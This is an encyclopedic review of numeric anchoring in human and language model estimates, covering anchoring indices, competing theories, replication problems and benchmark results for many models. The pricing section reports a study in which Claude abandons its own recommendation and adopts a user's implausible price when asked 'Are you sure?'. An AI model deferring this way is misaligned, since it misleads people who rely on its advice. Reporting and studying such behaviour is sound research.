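# Numeric anchoring in language model estimates and forecasts

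## What anchoring is and when it is an error

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift toward a number seen beforehand, called the anchor, even when that number carries no information about the quantity being estimated. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1970s, and economists have looked for it in financial analysts' forecasts. More recently, researchers have found it in language models, which people now ask for estimates and forecasts.

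The best-known demonstration comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants estimated various percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that are African. Before each question, an experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of them that stopped on a number between 0 and 100. They first judged whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

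A wheel of fortune has no connection with the membership of the United Nations, so the spin should not have affected the estimates. The 10 and the 65 were irrelevant anchors, meaning anchors that carry no information about the quantity being estimated. Many of the numbers people see before making a judgement are informative anchors, such as the asking price of a house or a company's profit last year. These are evidence, so moving an estimate toward them can be sensible. Much of the difficulty in this subject is telling when movement toward an anchor is sensible and when it is an error.

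### Two ways to test for it

The standard test for anchoring is a two-step procedure modeled on the wheel-of-fortune experiment. The tester first asks whether a quantity is above or below the anchor, then asks for an estimate. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) used this procedure on language models in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. In one example, they ask a model whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. The model answers "higher" or "lower" and then estimates the number. They ask the same question with a different anchor in other runs, and the anchoring effect is the difference between the two sets of estimates.

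Numerical priming is a weaker treatment in which the tester mentions an unrelated number before the question but asks for no comparison. Huang and colleagues told models that a slot machine had stopped on 114, then asked for the weight of a pelican in kilograms. *Anchoring effect*, a review chapter by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a 1996 experiment on people by Wilson and colleagues. Some participants copied five pages of numbers between 4,421 and 4,579, while others copied five pages of words. All of them then estimated how many students at the University of Virginia would get cancer in the next 40 years, and those who had copied numbers gave higher estimates.

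The procedures differ in whether people have to compare the number with the quantity they are estimating. Someone who has to decide whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords must at least briefly treat 2,500 as a possible answer. Without such a comparison, someone estimating a pelican's weight does not have to consider 114 as a possible answer.

A tester who picks anchors by intuition may use an extreme anchor for one question and a mild one for the next, which makes the results impossible to compare. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) first asked a calibration group the questions without anchors, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers as the low and high anchors. This makes the anchors equally extreme on every question, relative to the estimates of people who know about as much as the participants.

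Researchers have varied almost everything beyond these basics. *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) pools the raw data of 96 studies, with 21,359 participants, 412 different questions and 88,914 individual estimates. It codes each study by how the anchor came about. Some anchors were explicitly random, like a die roll or the last digits of a phone number. Some appeared in the question with no explanation. Others had some relevance to the answer, such as the year television was invented before a question about the telephone. Participants supplied some anchors themselves. For example, a person asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest is likely to think of 100°C first. It is not obvious that all of these should be called anchoring.

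### Measuring the pull

The usual measure for the two-step procedure is the anchor index, which divides the gap between the answers by the gap between the anchors:

anchor index = (median answer after the high anchor − median answer after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose one group sees an anchor of 200 and another sees 1,000, and their median answers are 400 and 700. The answers differ by 300 and the anchors by 800, so the index is 300 ÷ 800 = 0.375. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers differed by as much as the anchors did. For the United Nations question, the index is 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36. Huang and colleagues put the usual human range at around 0.4 to 0.6.

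The same calculation can be applied outside laboratory quizzes. Mussweiler and colleagues describe an experiment in which trial judges, with more than 15 years of experience on average, read a rape case and a sentencing demand that they knew came from a computer science student acting as prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered 12 months. Dividing that difference by the 22-month gap between the demands again gives an index of roughly 0.36.

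The plain index works badly when the plausible answers span several orders of magnitude. A question about the length of the Mississippi, which *What have I just done?* cites from Jacowitz and Kahneman's work, came with anchors of 70 and 2,000 miles, the second almost 29 times the first. On questions like this people tend to err by factors and not by fixed amounts, and the high anchor dominates the sum. The remedy is to take logarithms first:

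logarithmic index = ln(answer after the high anchor ÷ answer after the low anchor) ÷ ln(high anchor ÷ low anchor)

If the true value is 100, anchors 1.5 times above and below it are 150 and about 66.7. If the answers are 110 and 100, the logarithmic index is ln(1.1) ÷ ln(2.25), or 0.095 ÷ 0.811, which is about 0.12. The plain formula also gives 0.12 because the anchors are close together. The two formulas give different results when the anchors are far apart. Anchors of 10 and 1,000 with answers of 50 and 200 give a plain index of 0.15 and a logarithmic one of 0.30, because a fourfold difference in the answers is a large share of a hundredfold difference in the anchors on a logarithmic scale. The logarithmic formula needs positive numbers, so it doesn't work for a quantity like profit, which can be negative.

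Both versions need two anchors. For a single estimate, Open Anchoring Quest used a different score, the distance from anchor to estimate divided by the distance from anchor to truth. With an anchor of 200, a truth of 600 and an estimate of 400, the score is 0.5. Unlike in the two-anchor versions, a lower score means more anchoring, and 0 means the estimate equals the anchor. The score also doesn't separate anchoring from ignorance, since someone who would have said 400 without seeing the anchor gets the same 0.5.

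Details of the calculation can change what a reported index means. Huang and colleagues take its absolute value because, on a few questions, a model's answers moved in the opposite direction from the anchors. This keeps opposite movements from cancelling in the average, but it also counts movement away from an anchor as anchoring and turns random variation into a positive number. To guard against random variation, they count a question as anchored only if the index is above 0.4 and a statistical test finds a difference between the two groups of answers. For numerical priming, they instead use a relative error: the average size of the change from the unanchored answer, as a fraction of that answer. This measure ignores direction, so one has to look at the answers themselves to learn whether the slot machine moved them toward 114.

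### Why people anchor

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, move in the direction that seems right and stop too soon. Their second experiment fits this explanation well. They gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product on a blackboard. Students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median answer of 512, while students who saw the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. The right answer is 40,320. The students had time for only the first few multiplications, which give larger results when they start with the 8. They seem to have extrapolated from these partial results, but not nearly far enough, so their anchors were numbers they had worked out themselves rather than numbers they were given.

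The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later described the process as a loop. A person tests whether a value is plausible, adjusts it if it is not, and repeats this until a value passes. Since plausible values form a range around the truth, the person stops at the edge of that range nearest the anchor. People asked for the freezing point of vodka, for example, think of 0°C, know it is too high, and work downward until a value seems plausible. Mussweiler and colleagues point out that this account does not explain why estimates also move toward plausible anchors, which give people no reason to adjust.

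Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler developed an alternative theory, selective accessibility, in the 1990s. It holds that the comparison question affects the estimate by bringing certain facts to mind. To decide whether African countries make up more or less than 65% of the United Nations, people test the possibility that the share *is* 65% by recalling facts that would fit, such as the size of the continent. Those facts are then easier to recall when they make their own estimate. To test this, an experiment had people compare the average price of a German car with either 40,000 or 20,000 marks, then recognise words as quickly as they could. People were faster on words like "Mercedes" and "BMW" after the high anchor, and faster on words associated with cheap cars after the low one. The theory also explains why a question about the height of the Brandenburg Gate moves estimates of its height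 more than estimates of its width, since the number alone should affect both equally.

For some years this was the leading explanation for the effect of anchors that an experimenter provides. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, regard it as falsified, citing work by Bahník and by Harris and colleagues, who failed to replicate one of its key results.

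Röseler and Incerti's team also tested the adjustment theory. They expressed it as a formula in which a person moves a fixed distance, pauses, and moves again until the steps run out. Someone who moves 50 kilometres every two seconds will have moved 100 kilometres after five seconds and 200 after eight, so people with less time should give estimates closer to the anchor. Across four preregistered studies with 898 participants, the team found no such effect. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers, some with a two-minute limit, after being given hints that served as anchors and were set at double or half the true length. The anchors had a strong effect, with estimates averaging 1,567 kilometres longer after high anchors than after low ones, but the effect was about the same size with and without the limit. This study was an imperfect test because the people under the limit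 reported feeling hardly any more hurried than the others, even though they finished in less than half the time.

Another view accepts that people stop adjusting early but denies that this is a flaw. *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012) starts from a family of algorithms that estimate a quantity by taking many small random steps, favouring steps toward more probable values. The estimates are biased toward the starting point during the early steps, which statisticians call burn-in, but after enough steps the starting point no longer matters. If the mind works in a similar way and each step takes time, the best moment to stop may come before the bias has gone.

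A simplified example shows why. Suppose an anchor lies 100 units from the value a person would reach with unlimited thought, each step removes a fifth of the remaining gap, and the time for a step is worth 5 units of accuracy. The first step removes 20 units and is well worth taking, while the seventh removes a little over 5 and is barely worth taking. The eighth would remove only about 4, so the person should stop after the seventh, with a gap of about 21 units remaining. The estimate is predictably too close to the anchor, even though stopping there was the person's best option.

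Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested this in two experiments. People adjusted less when time was penalized more heavily and more when errors were, whether they came up with the anchor themselves or the experimenter supplied it. Röseler and Incerti's team object that the set-up differed so much from ordinary anchoring experiments that it may not have measured anchoring.

The evidence does not yet settle which theory of anchoring is right. A preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, compared the theories' predictions. Anchoring was stronger when people had to keep something else in mind and when the anchors were more extreme, and weaker among people who felt they knew more about the subject. These results fit adjustment, and accounts that attribute anchoring to noise in people's judgements, better than they fit selective accessibility.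 But time pressure should also increase anchoring by cutting adjustment short, and it did not do so in these studies.

The dispute matters in practice because each theory implies a different remedy. If people stop adjusting too early, more steps of thought should help. If the anchor has made them think of one-sided facts, they need facts on the other side. Another, more mundane possibility, which Mussweiler and colleagues call conversational inference, is that people assume a questioner who mentions a number has a reason for it. In that case, telling them that the number is random should be enough.

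### How strong the human effect is, and where it fails to replicate

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Schley and Weingarten, is the largest summary of the human evidence. It gathers 2,601 effect sizes, 1,280 of which compare a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.825, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 80% of the people who saw the high anchor gave an answer above the average of those who saw the low one. That effect is large by the standards of psychology, and it stayed large after Schley and Weingarten corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish studies that find an effect over those that don't. Röseler and Weber's team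 likewise found no difference between published and unpublished studies in their dataset.

Schley and Weingarten estimate, however, that about 94% of the variation around the average reflects real differences between the studies and not chance. The effect was smaller, or absent, with numerical priming, random anchors and anchors from a different dimension (a height before a question about a width). It was also smaller when people had a financial incentive to be accurate or when the study used debiasing, meaning any procedure intended to reduce a systematic error in judgement.

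The evidence that paying participants reduces anchoring is weak. Tversky and Kahneman found that payment made no difference, and the 1,968-person experiment found that it made little or none. The meta-analysis found smaller anchoring effects in studies that paid participants, but those studies may also differ from unpaid ones in other ways. The experiment is more trustworthy on this point because it assigned the payment conditions itself.

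Numerical priming has the worst record. In a well-known 2008 study, participants who saw a picture of a football player thought he was more likely to make a sack in his next game when his jersey number was 94 than when it was 54. A large replication project later tested this kind of priming and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021), a post on a psychology blog, reexamined the published studies and found signs of selective publication, with many results just past the threshold of statistical significance. After it corrected for this, the average effect was indistinguishable from zero. An earlier meta-analysis of nearly the same studies still found a moderate effect after its own correction, so the answer depends somewhat on how one codes the studies. The strongest surviving result came from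 1,477 sales at a vintage car auction, where bids followed the price of the previous car, but that price is hardly an unrelated number. Claims about numbers flashed too briefly to notice have held up no better, and two close replications of one such experiment failed.

The post concludes that there is no support for the idea that irrelevant numbers bias judgements at all. This is too broad, because its evidence concerns numbers that participants were not asked to consider, whereas in the two-step procedure participants do consider the number. However, Schley and Weingarten found reduced or null effects in some conditions, including when anchors were random. The wheel of fortune, the most famous demonstration of anchoring, produces a random anchor and so belongs to one of the less dependable kinds.

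The difference between g and the anchor index matters when comparing this literature with work on language models. The anchor index divides the shift in the answers by the distance between the anchors, while g divides it by the standard deviation of the answers. If a model's answers average 100 after an anchor of 50 and 104 after an anchor of 150, with a standard deviation of 2, then g is 2, which would be a very large effect in psychology. The anchor index is 0.04, which is too small to matter for most purposes.

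### When moving toward a number is a mistake

Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a standard. Suppose that your own estimate of some quantity is 100, and a source that is exactly as precise as you are, and that worked independently, puts it at 150. You have no reason to favour either figure, so you should split the difference and say 125. In general:

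revised estimate = own estimate + w × (the number − own estimate)

The weight w is the number's precision divided by the sum of its precision and that of your own estimate. Precision means one over the variance, and the formula assumes both uncertainties follow a bell curve. If the two precisions are equal, w is one half. If the source's typical error is twice yours, its variance is four times yours, so w is one fifth and your estimate should move from 100 to 110. If the 150 came from a wheel of fortune, its precision as evidence is zero and your estimate should stay at 100.

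The anchor index alone cannot show a bias, because perfect reasoners can also have a high index. If the equally precise source gives 150 to one group and 50 to another, perfect reasoners who start from 100 will answer 125 and 75. Their answers differ by 50 and the anchors differ by 100, so the index is 0.5, in the middle of the usual human range. If the anchors came from two spins of a wheel, the same 0.5 would be entirely error. To identify a bias, one has to compare the index with the weight that the number deserved. This comparison can also show that a forecaster moved too little, as with an index of 0.2 toward the equally precise source.

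The source's independence matters as much as its precision. If the source got its 150 from a document you have already taken into account, the figure adds little information, and moving all the way to 125 counts the same evidence twice.

Most anchoring experiments fall between the reliable source and the wheel, because the number simply appears in the question and may or may not carry information. A person asked "more or fewer than 2,500 fjords?" might reasonably think the figure is somewhere near the truth, as it usually is in quiz questions. Mussweiler and colleagues address this in their instructions for a classroom demonstration, in which participants are told that a randomising device chose the anchors. Without that step, nobody can tell how much of the movement toward the anchor is bias and how much is a fair guess about the questioner. In the 1,968-person experiment, people moved less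 toward anchors that were less diagnostic, meaning less useful as evidence. Bayes' rule requires movement in that direction, so the result partly supports the view that people treat anchors as information.

In studies of people, only a plainly irrelevant anchor gives a clean test of error, and the effect is weaker with such anchors. The headline g of 0.825 mixes error with reasonable inference in unknown proportions, so it does not measure how irrational people are.

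Lieder and colleagues argue that some remaining bias, even toward a useless number, may be acceptable in exchange for a quick answer. That excuses the person who makes the estimate, but anyone who relies on it still has a number that is off in a predictable direction and would want to correct it.

Real forecasts seldom have a known w to compare with, so they have to be tested against outcomes. The forecast error is the realised value minus the forecast. If forecasters give an anchor its proper weight, their errors over many cases should be uncorrelated with the anchor. Someone who says 140 in situations that warrant 125 whenever the anchor is high will be 15 too high on average in those cases, so their errors will be correlated with the anchor. Economists use such tests on financial analysts, whose anchors are nearly always informative.

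### Deference, herding and copying

Several other model behaviors can leave an estimate closer to a number in the context, and researchers who design an experiment carelessly will count them all as anchoring.

Deference to a user is agreement with a person. If a chatbot drops a good estimate because the user says "I think it's 150", the cause may be sycophancy, or the chatbot may be treating the user as a knowledgeable source. Deference can be distinguished from anchoring by presenting the same number without a person behind it, for example as the output of a slot machine. If the shift disappears, it was deference, or at least depended on somebody holding the opinion.

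Herding is movement toward other people's forecasts. An analyst may herd because the others know something, or because being wrong is safer for a career when others are wrong too. Herding requires other forecasters, whereas a forecaster can anchor without them, for example on last year's figure. The two overlap when the anchor is the consensus forecast, which is the mean or median of what professional forecasters have published. In that case, the size of the shift does not show whether herding or anchoring caused it.

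Copying means giving back the number in the prompt as the answer, and it produces a different pattern of answers from true anchoring. True anchoring would shift the whole distribution some way toward the anchor and leave few answers exactly on it. Suppose a model without an anchor answers about 500 every time. With an anchor of 1,000, it copies the anchor in 30 runs out of 100 and answers 500 in the rest, and it does the same with an anchor of 200. The average answers are 650 and 410, which give an anchoring index of 0.3 and look like ordinary anchoring. The medians are both 500 and give an index of 0. This is a good reason to use medians, as the standard formula does, and an even better reason to look at the full spread of answers. Medians no longer filter out copying once more than half of the answers are copies.

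### Language models as test subjects

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. A program then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce a different number each time. For this reason, Huang and colleagues asked most of their models each question 100 times per anchor. Each run can start from a blank conversation, so testers can give the same model the high anchor, the low anchor and no anchor with no memory carried over between runs, which is never possible with people.

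Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can read off how likely it is to give each candidate answer, without sampling answers. The model's certainty is the highest probability it gives to any one candidate before an anchor appears. Most models in public use have also been through instruction tuning, further training on examples of requests and suitable responses that teaches a text predictor to answer questions. This tuning may also encourage a model to treat everything in the prompt as relevant, much as people do with a questioner's numbers. Reasoning models are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers can search those steps for mentions of the anchor.

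## How far numbers in the prompt move model estimates

Many language models released up to early 2025 shifted their estimates toward numbers in the prompt about as far as people do. Several models from 2026 hardly shift toward a number the prompt describes as random, though some shift a long way toward the same number when the prompt attributes it to a reliable source. Some of this apparent improvement may be because newer models can answer more of the test questions from memory, which leaves less room for an anchor to affect their estimates.

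### Older models

An early study by Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released between 2022 and 2024. The prompts contained numerical hints worded as facts or expert opinions. Lou and Sun calculated 162 differences between answers given under different hints, and all but 11 fitted the anchoring pattern. The stronger models anchored too. However, a sensible person would also use a hint presented as a fact or an expert's opinion, so the study is less informative about how much of the change in answers was a mistake.

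Huang and colleagues covered more models and included plainly irrelevant anchors. Their dataset, SynAnchors, has 60 questions that use the two-step procedure and 40 that use numerical priming. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, drafted questions from a few human examples. Annotators then filtered the drafts, looked up the true values, and tested the models to make sure they did not already know the answers.

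For the two-step questions, the team combined its threshold of 0.4 with a significance level of p < 0.05. A priming question counted as anchored if the unrelated number changed the answer by more than 20% on average, at the same significance level. The team discarded the highest and lowest 15% of answers and capped each question's score at 1, so that a few wild answers could not dominate the averages. They tested 11 models:

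| Model | Two-step: mean index | Two-step: anchored | Priming: anchored | All questions: anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.59 | 58.6% | 36.8% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.39 | 38.5% | 45.0% | 42.4% |
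| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |

The share of anchored questions ranges from 22% to 61% across models, but the highest figure, for Qwen2.5-0.5B, is unreliable. Huang and colleagues excluded any question on which a model gave too few usable answers, and the smallest models often failed to give a usable number. The percentages for Qwen2.5-0.5B are consistent with each other only if all but two of its 60 two-step questions were excluded, so its 61% reflects almost only priming. The mean anchoring index was above the usual human range of 0.4 to 0.6 for two of the 11 models, within it for four and below it for five.

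The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, had lower overall anchoring rates than all the others, though the gap to GPT-4o is small. On the two-step questions, DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on 19 of 60, Qwen3 on 20 and GPT-4o on 22. A difference of two or three questions could easily be due to chance. On priming, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o. The reasoning models differed much more clearly from the small models, particularly on priming. An unrelated number changed Llama-3.2-1B's answers on two thirds of the priming questions and Qwen3's on only two of 40.

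These rates are probably higher than a random sample of everyday questions would give, because Huang and colleagues describe their curated questions as ones that effectively elicit anchoring. Another researcher, An-Sheng Jhang, reviewed the 60 two-step questions in 2026 and found that 19 had no factual answer because they asked about things like preferences, bargaining or pay. A model asked for a fair salary can reasonably take account of a figure in the question. The slot machine in the priming questions is a cleaner test, although its score does not reflect the direction in which the estimate moves.

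### The same number from a random generator and from a reliable source

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tried to separate a number's anchoring effect from the effect of the information it seems to carry. Jhang published the hypotheses and analysis plan in October 2026, before the main data collection, and completed the study in November. The anchoring experiment used 50 factual questions, 30 from SynAnchors and 20 newly written.

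Each question had a high anchor 1.5 times the true value and a low anchor equal to the true value divided by 1.5. For a true value of 600, the anchors were 900 and 400. In one condition, the prompt described the anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the true value was higher or lower. In another, it attributed the same number to a "reliable reference source". A third condition had no anchor. The model answered each question with a single number, in a fresh conversation without web search or other tools.

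The anchor in the first condition is irrelevant, so a model that handles evidence well should have an index near 0. The second condition uses an informative anchor, and the right index depends on the model's confidence in its own answer. Jhang used the logarithmic index and averaged it over the questions. The brackets below are 95% confidence intervals. The second column is based on 20 unanchored estimates from a separate set of ten trial questions, and gives the share in which the model recalled the true value.

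| Model | Knew the answer | Index, random number | Index, "reliable source" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 70% | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 85% | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 80% | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
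| gpt-oss-120b | 40% | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

As one would hope, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not move measurably toward the random number, but both moved almost halfway toward the same number when it came with a recommendation. If the movement was symmetrical, an index of 0.43 means that on a question with a true value of 600, GPT-6.1 Sol would answer about 714 after the high figure and 504 after the low one. Because the index is an average, the model could also have adopted the source's figure outright on some questions and ignored it on others.

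Gemini 3.8 Flash moved less toward the supposedly reliable source, and with more reasoning it barely moved. Since every anchor in the experiment was wrong by a factor of 1.5, this kept its answers closer to the truth. The same behavior would be undesirable if the source were reliable and the model's own estimate were uncertain. Jhang therefore treats the second index as a measure of sensitivity to the description of the source, not of accuracy.

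The last two rows of the table provide little evidence. Qwen3-8B's index of 0.95 toward random numbers is large, but its interval includes zero, and its index toward the reliable source is negative, which makes no sense as a considered response. This is probably because the main analysis has only one direct answer per question and condition, whereas Huang and colleagues mostly collected 100. If a model has no idea of an answer, it might give 10,000 in one conversation and 1,000 in the next. Because the anchors differ by a factor of only 2.25, that question gets an index of 2.8 or −2.8, depending on which conversation had the high anchor. A few such questions can greatly change the average across 50 questions.

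### Why known answers cannot test anchoring

If a model reliably recalls that a tower is 600 feet tall, its estimate will be 600 whether the prompt mentions 900 or 400. The index for that question is 0, even if the model anchors heavily whenever it is unsure. Including such questions pulls the average toward zero without measuring how the model handles uncertainty.

Jhang planned to exclude from the formal anchoring test any model that knew too many of the trial answers. This excluded GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Qwen3-8B served only as a descriptive comparison, so the formal test covered only Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b. It did not detect anchoring on random numbers in either model. The result for gpt-oss-120b is nearly uninformative because its interval ranges from strong movement away from the anchor to almost complete adoption of it.

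How much could known answers be hiding? If anchors have no effect on the questions a model knows, then

average index = share of questions it does not know × index on those questions

GPT-6.1 Sol knew 80% of the trial questions. If it also knew 80% of the 50 main questions, an index of 0.4, the bottom of the human range, on the rest would give an average of 0.08 across all 50. That is within Sol's interval, which extends to 0.09. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, which knew 70% of the trial questions, the top of the interval corresponds to an index of about 0.32 on the unknown questions. The data therefore suggest that Sonnet anchors less than people usually do on random numbers, but they cannot rule out a fairly human degree of anchoring in Sol. This calculation is only a rough guide because the shares come from ten trial questions.

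The results for the reliable source point the other way. If Sol had kept every answer it knew and copied the source on every other question, its average index would have been 0.20, but it was 0.43. The same calculation gives 0.30 for Sonnet, whose actual index was 0.49. Unless both models knew far fewer of the main questions than of the trial ones, they must have given up correct answers for wrong figures from a source that the prompt called reliable. Knowing the answer therefore did not stop them from changing it, and the near-zero index for random numbers probably reflects some real ability to disregard a number with no evidential value. It is still possible that random numbers exert a weak pull, and that knowing the answer is enough to block it but not the stronger pull of a recommended figure.

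*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) shows that a model's knowledge can completely change how far an anchor moves its estimates. The experiment gave gpt-oss-120b between 150 and 160 questions in each of several conditions. On ordinary general-knowledge questions, the median index was exactly 0 in every condition. On questions about invented quantities, which the model could not have known, it was between 0.90 and 1.01, meaning the model essentially returned the anchor. The prompts also varied the personality the model was told to adopt and whether they named the anchoring effect. Naming the effect slightly raised the index on invented quantities.

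An index of 1 on an invented quantity is not clearly an error. Under Bayes' rule, someone with no estimate of their own should give nearly full weight to a number that carries any information at all. When a prompt supplies one figure about something that does not exist, the model has hardly anything else to base an answer on. The study identifies a gap between people, who move about halfway toward an anchor even when they know something about the subject (it cites a human index of roughly 0.49), and gpt-oss-120b, which appears to jump from ignoring the anchor to repeating it. But the experiment contained no questions of intermediate difficulty, so it may have missed a middle range. A median index of 0 is also compatible with movement on nearly half of the questions.

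### How the choice of test changes the result

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring test. The versions covered nine models and three ways of delivering the anchor, and differed in system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), anchor distance, question content and treatment of outliers. The anchoring index ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies and truthfully reported that all three anchor like people. Other selections of three models could have shown no anchoring, or movement away from the anchor.

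Some of this spread must be chance, since the most extreme of 2,430 results will be extreme partly through luck. Anchoring in language models could therefore still be real despite Vaccaro's exercise, but any single combination of model and prompt is weak evidence. Running another version costs a few cents and takes seconds, so researchers can try many and publish one, leaving no record of the rest. Vaccaro recommends registering the exact models, prompts and analysis beforehand and disclosing the pilot tests. By that standard, Jhang's experiment has an advantage over most of the literature.

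The answer scale also affects how much anchoring a study measures. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including anchoring. The models gave estimates on an 11-point percentage scale, both without an anchor and after a higher-or-lower question. If an anchor shifts a model's belief from 42% to 44%, both estimates round to 40% and the effect disappears, whereas a shift from 44% to 46% is recorded as ten points. The design also has only one anchored condition, so a change caused by the extra question itself, whatever number it contains, counts as anchoring.

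An anchor's relevance and its place in the prompt can vary independently. Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues released the benchmark AnchorBench in August 2026 and ran it on 14 models. According to Jhang, it separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and places them in different parts of the prompt. If a benchmark varied only relevance or only placement, researchers could mistake how a model treats retrieved documents, for example, for how it treats useful numbers.

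### Negotiations, prices and scores

In a negotiation, the other side may put a number in the prompt to influence the outcome. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, simulated price negotiations and instructed the models playing the sellers to exploit the anchoring effect. They evaluated the results with an objective and a subjective measure and found that the anchor influenced models much as it influences people, though reasoning models were less affected.

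A seller's opening price is an informative anchor because it reveals something about what the seller hopes to get. It is a poor guide to the value of the goods, since the seller can choose any figure and gains from a high one. The result of a negotiation is also an indirect measure of anchoring, because the opening price can affect the result without changing the buyer's estimate of value. A buyer who thinks a used bicycle is worth $50 may still pay $70 because the seller will not go lower.

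Users can also introduce an anchor without meaning to. A shop owner, for example, might mention the price they have in mind when asking a chatbot what to charge for a product. Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, collected about 350,000 price recommendations from Claude and ChatGPT to see how such suggestions affect the advice. The effect was largest when the user asked "Are you sure?" after the model had made its recommendation. Claude then often dropped its own price and adopted the user's, even when the user's price was implausible. ChatGPT revised its prices more cautiously.

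A suggested price is an informative anchor if the user knows the costs or the customers, but the model often cannot tell whether they do. An implausible suggestion deserves little weight. The question "Are you sure?" contains no number and almost no evidence, so a rational adviser would hardly change the recommendation in response. The model's switch therefore looks more like deference to the user than anchoring in the strict sense. The suggested price determines the new recommendation, but the model adopts it only under social pressure. For a business that relies on the recommendation, the cause matters less than how easily the model can abandon a price it presented confidently and argued for well.

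Language models increasingly grade the work of other language models, and the grader's prompt may include the score an earlier draft received. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined how such scores affect grading across 185,271 evaluations by eight models. On a fixed set of 20 texts, seven of the eight models shifted their grades toward the earlier score when it was added to the prompt with other information. Because the other information could also have affected the grades, the score may account for only part of the shift.

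An earlier score for the same text is an informative anchor, so a grader could reasonably give it some weight. It deserves less weight if the same model produced it, because the two judgements are then not independent, and less still if the text has since changed. Suppose a first draft deserved and received a 5 out of 10, and the revision deserves an 8. A grader that moves 40% of the way back toward the old score will give the revision a 6.8. Software that repeatedly rewrites and regrades a text would then underrate improvements, and a first score that was too high would keep inflating later ones.

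### Do stronger models anchor less?

The lower rates in newer and larger models could come from better judgement about which numbers to use, or from knowing more. SynAnchors does not fully separate these explanations. Its annotators checked that the models did not know the answers, but a model can still have partial knowledge. A model that cannot recall how many fjords Norway has may still be confident that the number lies between 1,000 and 2,000, and an anchor of 5,000 will move its estimate less than that of a model with no idea. The benchmark also works less well for newer models because they know more of the answers. Six of Jhang's ten trial questions came from SynAnchors, and the commercial models from 2026 knew at least 70% of the answers in that trial.

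Models can also resist an anchor without knowing the answer. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that models anchored less when they were more confident, and that confidently wrong models resisted anchors as well as accurate ones. A low anchor index can therefore be a sign of misplaced confidence as much as of good judgement. They also found that high anchors had more effect than low ones, which an index calculated from the gap between the two does not show.

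*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, a small test of five models in a pricing scenario, fits this account. With 20 runs per model in each of two anchoring conditions, it reports an index of 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5. Each of the other three models gave the same price in all 40 of its runs, whatever the anchor. They could not have memorised the true price, because there wasn't one. They may have put so much probability on one figure that the anchor could not change their answer.

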